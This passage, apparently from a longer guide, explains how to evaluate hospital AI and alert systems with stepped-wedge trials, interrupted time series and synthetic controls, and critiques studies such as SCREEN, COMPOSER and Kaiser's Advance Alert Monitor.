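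Trials of predictive models for deterioration are no clearer overall. Yin and colleagues estimated that the odds of death outside intensive care were 22% higher with such models, but the interval ran from 39% lower to more than double. They left CONCERN out of that estimate, partly because its trial included intensive care units. CONCERN's large reduction in deaths therefore still needs to be confirmed in a second trial.

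### Effects that reach every cluster

A cluster trial measures the difference between groups, so it misses anything that changes all of them equally. If a company stops hiring junior staff because it expects AI to do their work, offices with and without the tool will both shrink, and comparing them will show no effect on jobs.

Shared resources can also bias the comparison, as when an alert draws intensive care staff away from other wards. In CONCERN, the score may have helped wards that had it get their patients into scarce intensive care beds ahead of patients from other wards. That benefit could shrink once every ward had the score and none had an advantage.

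Randomising whole hospitals, as the trial of medical emergency teams did with 23, would avoid most of this. But CONCERN had only four hospitals, which can be assigned to two equal arms in just six ways.

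## How does a stepped-wedge rollout work, and when does it mislead?

In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward, school or office starts without the system, switches it on at a randomly assigned time, and has it by the end. On a chart of the schedule, the area with the system widens step by step, which gives the design its name. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, describe it as useful where people think it unethical to withhold a treatment altogether, or where an organisation can't introduce it everywhere at once. If a hospital can train only five wards at a time, it can turn the rollout into an experiment by drawing lots for the order, which takes little extra work.

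The design lets researchers compare wards that have the system with wards still waiting in the same month, and compare each ward with its own past. Randomisation protects only the first comparison, because the second is a before-and-after comparison with the usual problems. The reliability of the result therefore depends heavily on how the analysis combines the two.

### Separating the system from the calendar

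A hypothetical stepped-wedge rollout covers two wards of equal size over three periods. Without the system, 2% of patients would die in the first period, 3% in the second and 4% in the third. The system cuts deaths by a fifth. Ward A switches it on in period 2 and ward B in period 3.

| Death rate | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 2.0% | 2.4% (with system) | 3.2% (with system) |
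| Ward B | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.2% (with system) |

The death rate averages 2.9% across the three results with the system and 2.3% across the three without it. The system therefore appears to raise deaths, even though it prevents a fifth of them wherever it is on. This happens because most of the results with the system come from period 3, when patients were most likely to die anyway. Comparing the wards within period 2 gives the right answer, with 2.4% in ward A, which had the system, against 3.0% in ward B, which did not.

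The standard analysis, which the statisticians Hussey and Hughes published in 2007, deals with this by giving each period its own effect:

outcome = period effect + treatment effect + cluster effect + error

In symbols, the outcome of patient k in ward i during period j is:

Yᵢⱼₖ = μ + βⱼ + δXᵢⱼ + αᵢ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here μ is the starting level and βⱼ is whatever period j does to every ward, such as a bad winter. αᵢ is the lasting difference between ward i and the average ward. Xᵢⱼ is 1 if the ward has the system in that period and 0 if it does not, so δ is the effect of the system. With two wards and three periods, and no limit on how much the wards can differ, the estimate of δ is:

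(A₂ − B₂) − ½[(A₁ − B₁) + (A₃ − B₃)]

The first bracket is the gap between the wards in the only period when just one of them had the system. The rest is the average gap in periods 1 and 3, when either both wards had the system or neither did, and the model treats this average as the lasting difference between them. The average gap is zero in the example, so the estimate is −0.6 percentage points, which is the true effect in period 2. Expressed as a ratio, the reduction is exactly a fifth.

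### The SCREEN trial

The SCREEN trial tested an electronic sepsis alert in five hospitals of Saudi Arabia's Ministry of National Guard. The alert uses a simple rule, not machine learning. The software gives a patient one point each for low blood pressure (a systolic reading of 100 or less), fast breathing (at least 22 breaths a minute) and reduced alertness (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*). If a patient scores two points within 12 hours, a message appears on the nurse's and the doctor's screens, and a handheld device notifies the nurse in charge of the ward. The trial is still a useful guide for AI, because a hospital would introduce a machine-learning alert in much the same way and face the same problems in evaluating it.

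The researchers randomly divided 45 wards into nine sequences of five. The software ran in silent mode on every ward for the first two months. Then, at each step, five more wards got visible alerts, until all 45 had them.

Staff were trained shortly before their ward switched to the alert, and managers had a dashboard showing how quickly nurses and doctors acknowledged alerts. As at MetroHealth, the trial therefore tested a package of changes, not the alert alone.

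The researchers estimated an intraclass correlation of 0.22 from past records, which is very high. With a correlation that high, if a trial compared different wards only after the launch, each ward would provide no more information than about five independent patients. The stepped wedge avoids most of this loss of information because it also compares each ward with its own past, which cancels out lasting differences between wards.

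The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and its results appeared in *JAMA* in 2025. Critical Care Reviews summarises them:

| | Alert visible | Alert hidden | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 29,442 | 30,613 | |
| Deaths in hospital within 90 days | 937 (3.2%) | 961 (3.1%) | Risk 15% lower (7% to 23% lower) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | Risk 14% lower (6% to 22% lower) |
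| New drug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | Odds 12% lower (1% to 22% lower) |
| "Code blue" emergency calls | 1.0% | 0.6% | Odds 24% higher (2% to 50% higher) |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | Odds 20% higher (11% to 31% higher) |
| *C. difficile*, a bowel infection linked to antibiotics | 0.6% | 0.5% | Odds 30% higher (3% to 65% higher) |

If all the adjusted figures are right, then for every 1,000 patients admitted, the alert prevented about 5 deaths and led to about 7 more patients starting dialysis. The alert was also linked to more emergency calls, which is odd if it prevented deaths. *electronic sepsis screening and mortality*, a report on the *JAMA* paper, notes that the extra calls may not reflect a real rise in cardiac arrests, and that changes in antibiotic treatment might explain the dialysis and the infections. Staff did respond to the alerts. Among patients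 who triggered one, 14.4% got intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when it was hidden.

### Does the result depend on the adjustment?

The raw death rates were almost the same, so the whole 15% reduction comes from the adjustment. This was the main dispute about the trial, and the pandemic made it worse. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* points out that patients without the alert mostly came early in the trial and those with it mostly came late. When COVID-19 reached Saudi Arabia in March 2020, only ten of the wards had switched to visible alerts. Under the trial's schedule, about 41% of the ward-months with hidden alerts fell before then, compared with 4% of those with visible alerts. At admission, 11.8% of patients in the alert group had a COVID-19 diagnosis, compared with 5.2% in the other group.

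The article also calls the benefit tiny, using the raw rates to calculate that the alert would have to cover 1,000 patients to prevent one death. Readers of Sensible Medicine replied that raw rates mean little in this design, and the two-ward example shows they are right. The raw death rate was actually slightly higher with the alert, so the article's calculation also gets the direction of the difference wrong. On the adjusted figures, the alert prevented one death for roughly every 200 patients admitted, which would be a large benefit for an on-screen message. The readers added that the real question is whether the researchers adjusted for time well enough.

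For the 15% to be correct, patients in the alert group must have been about 19% more likely to die than the others before the alert did anything:

(3.18% ÷ 0.85) ÷ 3.14% ≈ 1.19

That is a difference of 0.6 percentage points. The share of patients with COVID-19 was 6.6 points higher in the alert group, so COVID-19 alone could account for the difference if those patients' risk of death was about 9 points higher than everyone else's. A gap that size is quite believable for 2020 and 2021. The alert group also had a larger share of patients with weakened immune systems, 22.7% against 15.8%.

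*Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021) set out the model before the data were complete, so the researchers did not choose the adjustment after seeing the result. The model allowed for differences between hospitals and for whether a ward was treating COVID-19 patients. The researchers left wards out of the analysis while those wards served as intensive care units. The standard model gives each period its own unconstrained effect, but the plan used random effects for periods. These pull the estimates for different periods towards each other, so they may not remove all of a trend.

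Because most of the later patients had the alert, an imperfect adjustment could bias the result in either direction. If deaths were rising and the model adjusted for only part of the rise, the alert would look less effective than it was. But treatment for COVID-19 also improved during the trial. If the model held the risk of death on COVID-19 wards constant, the alert's estimated benefit could include some of that improvement.

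The alert rates give more reason for doubt. The same rule ran on every ward, but 14.6% of patients triggered an alert when alerts were visible, compared with 17.6% when they were hidden. Patients in the visible-alert group were 19% more likely to die, so one would expect them to trigger more alerts. Earlier treatment or changes in how nurses recorded vital signs might explain the lower rate.

The other is that deaths did not clearly fall among the patients who triggered an alert, as Derek Angus, an editor at *JAMA*, said in JAMA Clinical Reviews' *Critical Care Clinical Trials Summary*. The researchers had calculated how many patients they needed by assuming that the alert would help only those patients. Angus suggested that alerts change how staff watch over everybody on a ward, which is possible, since the training and dashboards covered everyone. Fewer patients triggered the visible alert,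 so those who did may also have been sicker, which would hide a benefit. But a poor adjustment for time would also produce a fall in deaths mainly among people who never had an alert.

Some patients in the comparison group were also exposed to the alert, after moving to another ward or staying until their own ward switched. Nurses acknowledged 12.2% of the alerts that should have been hidden. This contamination would make the alert look less effective.

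The trial counted anyone who left hospital alive as a survivor, which is a weakness in its outcome measure. SCREEN is decent evidence that alerts combined with training can save lives, but it is weaker than you would think from its p-value (below 0.001). One reader of Sensible Medicine argued that the hospitals could have randomised individual patients, as MetroHealth did, which would have avoided any adjustment for time. But if part of the benefit came from better habits across a ward, control patients on that ward would have benefited too, contaminating the comparison.

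### When the effect changes over time

Even with a perfect adjustment for the calendar, the standard model can still mislead, because it assumes that a system has its full effect in the first period after a ward switches and keeps the same effect from then on. This may be wrong for many AI systems. Staff may need months to learn when to trust alerts, or they may take them seriously at first and later start to ignore them.

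In a variation on the two-ward example, the system prevents 0.2 deaths per 100 patients in a ward's first period of use and 0.8 in its second.

| Death rate | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 2.0% | 2.8% (with system) | 3.2% (with system) |
| Ward B | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.8% (with system) |

The system lowers deaths in every period, by an average of 0.5 points across the two stages. The formula gives:

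(2.8 − 3.0) − ½[(2.0 − 2.0) + (3.2 − 3.8)] = −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1

The standard analysis therefore estimates that the system slightly increases deaths. In period 3, both wards have the system, but ward A does better because it has had the system longer. The model attributes this gap to ward A being safer in general, and subtracts half of it from the estimated benefit. In effect, ward A serves as a control for ward B even though ward A is already using the system.

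Kenny and colleagues worked out how far this can go. They define exposure time as the time since a ward switched, and show that the standard estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at each exposure time. The weights add up to 1, but some can be negative. With Q sequences, the weight on the effect after s periods is:

w(s) = 6(s − Q − 1)[(1 + 2φQ)s − (1 + φ + φQ)Q] / [Q(Q + 1)(φQ² + 2Q − φQ − 2)]

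Here φ is the correlation between a ward's average results in two different periods. It can be close to 1 even with a small intraclass correlation, because averages over many patients contain little random noise. For a trial with SCREEN's nine sequences, planned ward sizes and planned intraclass correlation, φ is about 0.98 and the weights are:

| Periods since switching | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
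|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

The estimate mostly reflects the first few months after a switch. From the sixth period on, a bigger benefit makes the estimated benefit smaller.

*Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* (Halkiewicz and Alexeev, 2026) reports that if an effect grows by the same amount every period, the estimate is only half of the first period's effect, however long the trial lasts. This is exact when the model puts no limit on how much wards differ, and nearly exact here. With nine sequences, a system whose effect rose steadily from 1 to 9 would have an average effect of 5 but an estimated effect of 0.5. If the effect instead fell steadily from 9 to 1, the average would still be 5 but the estimate would be 9.5, larger than the effect ever was.

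This matters for sepsis alerts because staff often tire of them. SCREEN's 15% reduction could overstate the alert's long-run effect if the alert worked best when it was new, or understate it if staff got better at using it. SCREEN's model was not quite the standard one, so these weights apply to it only roughly.

The weights also depend on the schedule, so two trials of the same system could reach different answers because one switched its wards faster, as *Surrogate-Assisted Estimation of Exposure-Time Effects in Stepped-Wedge Trials with Administratively Censored Outcomes* (2026) points out. Economists found the same problem in staggered rollouts where nobody randomised the order. Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that the usual estimate for such a rollout is an average of many two-group comparisons, including some where the control group already has the treatment.

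### Estimates that avoid the problem

The most direct solution is to estimate a separate effect for each exposure time and then average them. Kenny and colleagues call the result the time-averaged treatment effect. In the example, the effect in a ward's first period of exposure is −0.2 points, based on period 2. Period 3 is ward B's first period of exposure, so its effect then is also −0.2. Ward A does 0.6 points better than ward B in period 3, so its effect is −0.8. The average of −0.2 and −0.8 is −0.5, which is correct.

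This method assumes that a ward's first period with the system has the same effect whenever that period begins. That assumption could fail if the supplier released a better version between the two switches. Ward B would then start with a better system than ward A did, and researchers could not tell the effect of the new version from the effect of experience. They would need to keep the version fixed or have more wards switch at different times.

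The method also needs more data. In the two-ward example, its estimate has 2.3 times the variance of the standard one, so a trial would need 2.3 times as many patients to be equally precise. Halkiewicz and Alexeev cite research by Kenny and colleagues that found real trials commonly need 1.5 to 3 times as many, and often more. Some other methods reduce the extra data needed by assuming that the effect changes smoothly with exposure time, and others use only wards that are still waiting as controls.

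A check for whether the effect changes is often too weak to justify using the standard model when it finds no sign of change. Halkiewicz and Alexeev calculated how much the effect can vary in a complete stepped wedge before the 95% confidence interval contains the true average less than 90% of the time. In the two trials they reanalysed, the limit was only about 12% of the effect the trial was designed to detect, and making a trial bigger does not raise it.

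One of those trials withdrew weekend services such as physiotherapy from 12 hospital wards, and its effects varied about five times as much as the limit allows. The other trial, at 18 clinics, gave tuberculosis patients digital support with taking their medicine. It showed no sign of a changing effect, but that is weak evidence that the effect was constant, because the trial had only a 37% chance of detecting variation large enough to halve the interval's coverage. It is better to choose the more robust method in advance and recruit enough wards for it.

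A change to the schedule can reduce the number of extra wards needed for a robust estimate. In the last period of a stepped wedge, every ward has the system, so that period by itself can't show what the system does, only how wards that switched early differ from wards that switched late. Keeping a few wards waiting until the data are in would fix this, and those wards could still get the system afterwards. For a trial with 24 clusters and five periods, Halkiewicz and Alexeev found that holding back four clusters cut the variance of the robust estimate from 2.27 to 1.52 times that of the standard one. For most organisations, asking four wards to wait longer should be easier than recruiting dozens more.

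Researchers can also plan around a learning period. Kenny and colleagues mention using longer steps, ignoring the data from just after each switch, and choosing outcomes that respond quickly. In *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues describe a trial in nine Brazilian cities that takes the last approach. General practitioners switch, in monthly steps, from reading chest X-rays alone to reading them with AI. The main outcome is whether their readings match those of specialist radiologists, which can change on the first day of using AI. This outcome won't show whether patients recover faster. The researchers expect to publish results by January 2027.

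### An AI scribe at UW Health

An ambient scribe records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts the notes. UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, tested one in a 24-week stepped-wedge trial with 66 clinicians. The trial randomised individual clinicians instead of clinics, which makes sense for a tool that drafts one clinician's notes.

*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) describes a phase before the trial in which 20 other clinicians used the scribe for more than three months. During this phase, the share of diagnosis codes that the notes supported fell from 79% to 35%. The hospital's usual template had copied each visit's diagnoses into the note, but the template used with the scribe did not. A new template and more training brought the share back to its earlier level.

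Finding the fault early also protected the trial. If it had appeared after the first group of clinicians started, their first weeks would have been unusually bad, while later groups would have escaped the problem. The scribe's effect would have seemed to improve with time for a reason unrelated to experience.

This kind of software keeps changing, so the team also watched for sudden shifts. Every two weeks, it compared trends in visits with and without the scribe, looking at time spent on notes, after-hours work and use of the scribe. This can help the team spot a bad update, but it isn't a fair test of the scribe's benefit, because clinicians may choose to use the scribe for simpler visits.

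The trial's investigators reported a 20% reduction in burnout, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *New Podcast Episode Considers Impact of New Digital Technologies* (2026). Clinicians spent an average of 21 fewer minutes on notes and 30 fewer minutes working outside normal hours. The trial's plan specified measuring both per eight-hour workday. Professional fulfilment, the other half of the main outcome, showed only a trend towards improvement. UW Health has since expanded from 66 licences to more than 600.

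The burnout result is encouraging, but clinicians rated their own burnout and knew whether they had the scribe. Those still waiting may have felt worse partly because they were waiting. The time savings are harder to explain this way because they came from the hospital's records.

The schedule also limits what the trial can show about lasting benefits. The three groups got the scribe in weeks 1, 7 and 13, so every clinician in the trial had it for the last 12 weeks. The investigators said the effects lasted throughout the trial. Clinicians may well have stayed less burnt out than before, but without a comparison group in those weeks, we can't tell whether burnout would have fallen anyway. If UW Health had kept one group waiting until week 24, it could have compared the groups over the full six months.

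### A null result at Mayo Clinic

Mayo Clinic used AI software to rank patients who prefer a language other than English by medical complexity. Language services staff then messaged the nurses of patients on the list to say that the patient would benefit from an in-person interpreter and to explain how to arrange one. In *Improving In-person Interpreter Utilization in Complex Care*, Barwise, Strechen and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in 35 hospital units that adopted it in 60-day steps between May 2023 and June 2024.

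The messages made no detectable difference to how soon patients saw an interpreter. Patients got one at a 2% higher rate with the messages, but the confidence interval runs from 19% lower to 29% higher. The trial included 749 admissions before units switched and 672 after, or about six per unit in each 60-day step. With so few patients, the trial could easily have missed a useful improvement, and Barwise and colleagues suggest a larger one at several hospitals.

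A larger trial would be more useful if it also recorded what happened after each message. Nurses may not have read the messages, or may have asked for interpreters who weren't available, and a better ranking of patients would not fix either problem.

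## What can be learned when the rollout was not randomised?

Most organisations don't randomise when or where they introduce an AI system. They start everywhere on one date, or move from site to site in whatever order suits the people installing it. Researchers can still estimate the system's effect, but without randomisation they have to rely on an assumption about what would have happened without the system. They might assume that the old trend would have continued, or that the sites that adopted it would otherwise have changed in the same way as the sites still waiting. Some of these assumptions are much more plausible than others.

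### Projecting the old trend

An interrupted time series compares an outcome after a known start date with the path projected from repeated earlier measurements. It suits a system that reached everyone on the same day, because the organisation may then have nothing but its own past to compare with. The usual model is:

Y(t) = b₀ + b₁t + b₂D(t) + b₃(t − T)D(t) + error

Y(t) is the outcome in month t, such as the share of sepsis patients who died. T is the month when the system started, and D(t) is 0 before T and 1 from then on. b₀ is the level at the beginning of the records, and b₁ is the monthly change before the launch. b₂ is the jump at the launch, and b₃ is the change in the monthly trend afterwards. Extending the pre-launch line past the launch gives the counterfactual, b₀ + b₁t, so the estimated effect in month t is b₂ + b₃(t − T).

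Suppose a hospital's sepsis deaths start at 12% and fall by 0.1 points a month for a year. The hospital then switches on a tool that cuts them by a further 0.5 points, while the old decline continues:

| Share of sepsis patients who died | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| Last month | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| Average | 11.45% | 9.75% |
| Average without the tool | 11.45% | 10.25% |

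Comparing the two yearly averages gives a fall of 1.7 points, but 1.2 points of that come from the earlier trend, so the comparison makes the tool look more than three times as effective as it is. The model separates the earlier trend (b₁ = −0.1) from the tool's effect (b₂ = −0.5). Here b₃ is zero because the tool has its full effect at once. If staff instead took time to learn to use it, b₂ might be zero and b₃ might be −0.05, and the benefit would reach 0.3 points after six months.

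Allowing for the old trend can also make an effect look bigger. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team* reports that deaths at one hospital fell from 15.5 to 13.7 per 1,000 discharges after it introduced a rapid response team. That was 139 fewer deaths than the old rate would have produced. Mortality had been rising over the previous three years, and allowing for that raised the estimate to 264 fewer deaths. But the confidence interval for the relative risk became about twice as wide, because the researchers had to estimate the trend as well as the change.

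### How many months are enough?

Two earlier measurements are never enough, since a straight line passes exactly through any two points and leaves no sign of how much the results normally vary. Beyond that, the number needed depends on the noise in each month and the size of the effect. A hospital with 230 sepsis patients a month, about as many as Duke had, would see its monthly death rate move by roughly 2 points through chance alone. If the months vary independently around a straight line, the typical error in the estimated jump is as follows:

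| Months before the launch | Months after | Typical error in the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 2.2 points |
| 12 | 12 | 1.7 points |
| 24 | 12 | 1.4 points |
| 48 | 12 | 1.3 points |
| 48 | 48 | 0.8 points |

If the follow-up stays short, a longer baseline helps only up to a point. None of these records would be enough to reliably detect a drop of 0.5 points. Even with a year of data before the rollout and a year after, the hospital would have to pool its data with about 90 others of its size to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Comparing the two yearly averages has a smaller typical error, 0.8 points, but in the example above it would estimate the wrong quantity.

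Monthly results are not independent, because a flu outbreak or a shortage of nurses may last for several months, so a bad month tends to follow another bad month. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. If the errors in neighbouring months have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation fades steadily as months get further apart, the variance of a long-run average grows by a factor of about (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 3, so an average over 24 months is about as precise as one over 8 independent months. An analyst who ignores this will report a confidence interval that is much too narrow. Most statistical software can estimate the correlation and widen the interval, though it needs a fairly long record to do so well.

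Seasons can distort the projection too. Analysts can add a term for each season or calendar month, but with only one year of records they can't distinguish a winter peak from an upward trend that happened to end in winter. They need at least two full years of records from before the launch to do that.

Collecting data for longer cannot separate the effect of the AI system from that of another event that coincides with its launch. If new sepsis nurses started at the same time, for example, b₂ would include their effect, and more months of data would only make the estimate of the combined effect more precise. Labour-market studies of AI face the same difficulty, since many employers gained access to ChatGPT at the same time.

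### COMPOSER in San Diego

The COMPOSER study, discussed above, is the best-known use of this approach for a sepsis predictor. Boussina and colleagues included 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments, 5,065 from before the launch in December 2022 and 1,152 from the five months after it. They used a Bayesian structural time series, a method that Google researchers developed and companies often use to measure the effect of advertising.

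The method replaces the fixed straight line with a trend that can drift:

Y(t) = level(t) + effects of other measured factors + error

level(t + 1) = level(t) + slope(t) + random change

slope(t + 1) = slope(t) + random change

The researchers fitted this model to the months before the launch. Its other factors included the number of visits, the season, and patients' age, illnesses and COVID-19 status. The software then drew 1,000 samples of how deaths might have continued without the alert. The average of these samples is the counterfactual, and their spread shows how uncertain it is. The spread grows with time because the level and slope can drift further.

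| | Death rate | Deaths among 1,152 patients |
|---|---|---|
| If the earlier rate had continued | 10.3% | 119 |
| Projected without the alert | 11.4% (9.8% to 13.0%) | 131 |
| Observed | 9.5% | 109 |

Boussina and colleagues estimate that 22 more patients survived, a reduction in mortality of 1.9 percentage points, or 17%. More than half of that estimate comes from the model's projection that deaths would have risen. Compared with the earlier death rate, there were only about 10 fewer deaths, which could easily be due to chance.

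The projected rise could be right, since the follow-up ran from December to April and sepsis is often deadlier in winter. But the 23-month baseline included only one full winter and part of another, and both coincided with large waves of COVID-19. The researchers adjusted for whether each patient had the virus and for how busy the departments were, but other things may have made those winters worse, such as staff illness. If the model overestimated the winter effect, it would have projected too many deaths and exaggerated the benefit.

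The result is also close to the edge of statistical significance. Four more deaths would have put the observed rate inside the projected range.

Five months is too short to show whether the benefit lasts. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in the editorial *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, point out that staff may have responded well because they knew researchers were watching, and might respond less later. It is encouraging that nurses left only 5.9% of alerts unanswered and that their responses stayed consistent throughout the five months. Deaths fell clearly at only one of the two hospitals. The editorial suggests that patients at the other may have had illnesses for which prompt treatment helps less, which is plausible, though the difference may still be chance.

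Boussina and colleagues say that no other quality improvement project ran at the same time, so there is no obvious rival explanation. But they had no comparison group for the same months, because both departments used the alert. If one department had started six months after the other, the researchers could have checked whether sepsis deaths rose that winter in the department without the alert.

### Adding a comparison series

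A comparison series is a second set of repeated measurements that outside events should affect but the system shouldn't. It might come from other hospitals, or from patients in the same hospital with an unrelated illness. If deaths drop in both series when the system launches, the system probably isn't the reason.

With several possible comparison hospitals, an analyst has to decide how much weight to give each. Difference-in-differences normally takes their average change. A synthetic control instead looks for a weighted average of them that tracked the adopter closely before the launch, then uses the same weights afterwards as the counterfactual. In an invented case:

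| Share of sepsis patients who died | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital B, no alert | 10% | 9% |
| Hospital C, no alert | 14% | 12% |
| Synthetic control (75% B, 25% C) | 11% | 9.75% |
| Hospital A, with the alert | 11% | 9.25% |

The synthetic control estimate of the alert's effect is −0.5 points. A difference-in-differences analysis that gave B and C equal weight would estimate −0.25, because C's death rate started higher and had more room to fall. Matching a single earlier average is weak evidence, since many combinations of hospitals could do that by luck. A blend that follows hospital A through several years of ups and downs is much more convincing. Synthetic control fails if A's death rate was higher than every other hospital's, because a weighted average can't exceed its highest member.

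Analysts can test the result by pretending that each of the other hospitals adopted the alert and repeating the calculation. If 5 of 20 hospitals that changed nothing show a gap as large as the real one, the real one isn't good evidence. The San Diego researchers could have used death rates at other Californian hospitals in this way.

### Ten years of records in England

Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, had much longer records and a comparison series. They studied about 718,000 admissions for infections that can cause sepsis at four English NHS trusts, organisations that each run several hospitals. Three trusts had each introduced a sepsis screening tool that used fixed rules instead of machine learning, and one of these tools was on paper. The fourth introduced only a new electronic record system.

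| Trust | What it introduced | Start | Months of data | Adjusted odds of death at the start (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Paper tool | April 2016 | 119 | 7% lower (18% lower to 5% higher) |
| B | Digital alert | May 2016 | 85 | 4% lower (12% lower to 5% higher) |
| C | Digital alert | April 2017 | 118 | 17% lower (9% to 25% lower) |
| D | Electronic records only | March 2019 | 46 | 27% higher (1% to 60% higher) |

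In a simple before-and-after comparison, every trust with a tool had lower odds of death afterwards, by between 5% and 12%, so any of them could have claimed success. After the researchers adjusted for earlier trends and changes in the patients, only Trust C's fall was clear. Deaths at Trust B had already been falling before its alert. Deaths at Trust C had been rising, so the adjustment increased the estimated benefit there, although the paper's text gives it as 14% instead of 17%.

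The comparison group was patients with bleeding in the stomach or upper gut. Their deaths did not fall significantly when the tools arrived, which is some evidence against a general improvement in emergency care. A better test would have compared the change among infected patients directly with the change among those with bleeding, because a smaller group can improve just as much without the improvement being statistically significant.

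The new English guidance on coding sepsis is a serious rival explanation for Trust C's result, because Trust C's alert started in the same month, April 2017. Honeyford and colleagues had anticipated coding problems, so they sensibly selected patients by a broad list of bacterial infections rather than by a diagnosis of sepsis. They found that sepsis diagnoses rose when a tool arrived and again when the coding policy changed, and that the death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis fell even as the number of deaths rose.

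But the broad list may not have solved the problem. The study's figures imply that the list grew from about 1,400 patients a month before the alert to 2,600 after it at Trust C, and from 1,700 to about 4,000 at Trust B. At Trust D, it jumped from about 1,200 to 6,100 when the new record system arrived. Infections can't have increased fivefold, so the trust must have changed how it recorded patients, unless the published dates or counts are wrong. Honeyford and colleagues attribute Trust D's apparent rise in deaths to coding and recording. If a change in records can raise the apparent odds of death by 27% at one trust, it could also lower them by 17% at another. Adjusting for age and other illnesses helps only if staff recorded those consistently.

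### Kaiser Permanente's staggered rollout

Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group, staggered the rollout of its Advance Alert Monitor across its hospitals in northern California. Every hour, the software estimates the risk that a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 12 hours. Ward staff don't see this estimate. When it reaches 8%, a specially trained nurse working remotely checks the record and, if necessary, calls a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and contacts the doctor.

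Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, followed the rollout through 19 hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019. The three hospitals where they expected the most deaths and other bad outcomes went first, in random order. The order of the other 16 depended on geography and the availability of the installation teams, so the study was nearly a stepped-wedge trial.

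The researchers needed to know which patients would have triggered an alert at hospitals that didn't have the alerts yet. They used stored records to calculate the score retrospectively for patients treated at every hospital before and after the launch. This serves the same purpose as a silent mode, and an organisation can do it years later if it has kept the raw data.

Of the 43,949 hospital stays in which a patient reached the threshold, 15,487 came after the local launch. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of those patients had died, compared with 20.4% of the patients without the programme, a 23% lower risk. After adjustment for the hospital, the general trend, the season and how sick patients were, the risk was 16% lower (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%), or about 3 deaths prevented for every 1,000 ward patients.

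Several details make this more believable than the San Diego result. The raw death rate fell at all 19 hospitals. A one-off event can explain a drop at one launch date but is unlikely to coincide with launches spread over two and a half years. Deaths in hospital and deaths within 30 days fell by the same 4.6 points, so the programme did not just move dying patients elsewhere. Patients who never reached the threshold serve as a comparison group, and their risk of death barely changed (3% lower, with an interval from 7% lower to 2% higher). If care had been improving for everyone, they would probably have benefited too.

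At the last six hospitals to start the programme, between November 2018 and January 2019, the death rate among these patients fell from about 20% to about 11%. The programme is unlikely to have nearly halved deaths within weeks when its estimated overall effect was 16%. Part of the gap must come from comparing the final winter with an average of the previous three years. Another part may come from missed deaths, because the study ended on 28 February 2019 and Escobar and colleagues counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. Every hospital had the programme by then, so any deaths missed this way would make it look more effective.

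By a rough estimate, 1,000 patients reached the threshold in the final month. That is too few to explain the whole 16%, but enough to inflate it slightly. The researchers also modelled the general trend as a smooth curve, which can't follow a sudden dip. If deaths dipped for some other reason in the last months, when hardly any hospitals were still waiting, the analysis may have counted part of the dip as an effect of the programme. The analysis also estimated one constant effect, so the bias from exposure time in stepped-wedge trials could apply here too.

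It isn't clear how the programme would have saved lives. The researchers found no clinically important differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave or how often patients' resuscitation wishes changed. They say they can't rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture. Such a change might help mainly the sickest patients, in which case it would not show up in the healthier ones.

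*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* rates the study at moderate risk of bias, partly because hospitals that started early may have had better technology or more rapid response staff. Such differences matter less here because the analysis compares each hospital with its own past, which cancels out any lasting advantage. The rollout order would bias the result only if early hospitals were improving at a different rate from late ones.

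### One deterioration score, two hospital systems

Epic, which sells the sepsis model, also sells the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that a hospital patient will get worse. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital system, reports on a study in *NEJM AI* of the index's use with more than 23,000 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The odds of death were 24% lower before adjustment and 18% lower after it.

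Unlike at Kaiser, there is a clear sign that staff acted differently. The software notified rapid response teams directly when a patient reached the highest-risk threshold. The share of high-risk stays with a call to the team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, according to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

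Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* reports that the group began checking the index at its largest teaching hospital in February 2023, while it was still installing Epic's whole record system elsewhere, a project due to finish in October 2024. Staff still learning new software may record less and respond more slowly, so results might improve over the following year even without an alert. A new system can also change which patients count as high-risk, because the score depends on what staff enter. Trust D in England is an example of how much a change of records can distort measured mortality.

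The researchers attributed the benefit to staff education, greater awareness, alerts and automatic calls working together, not to the score alone, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. One of them, Stephen O'Mahony, credited "the partnership around the algorithm".

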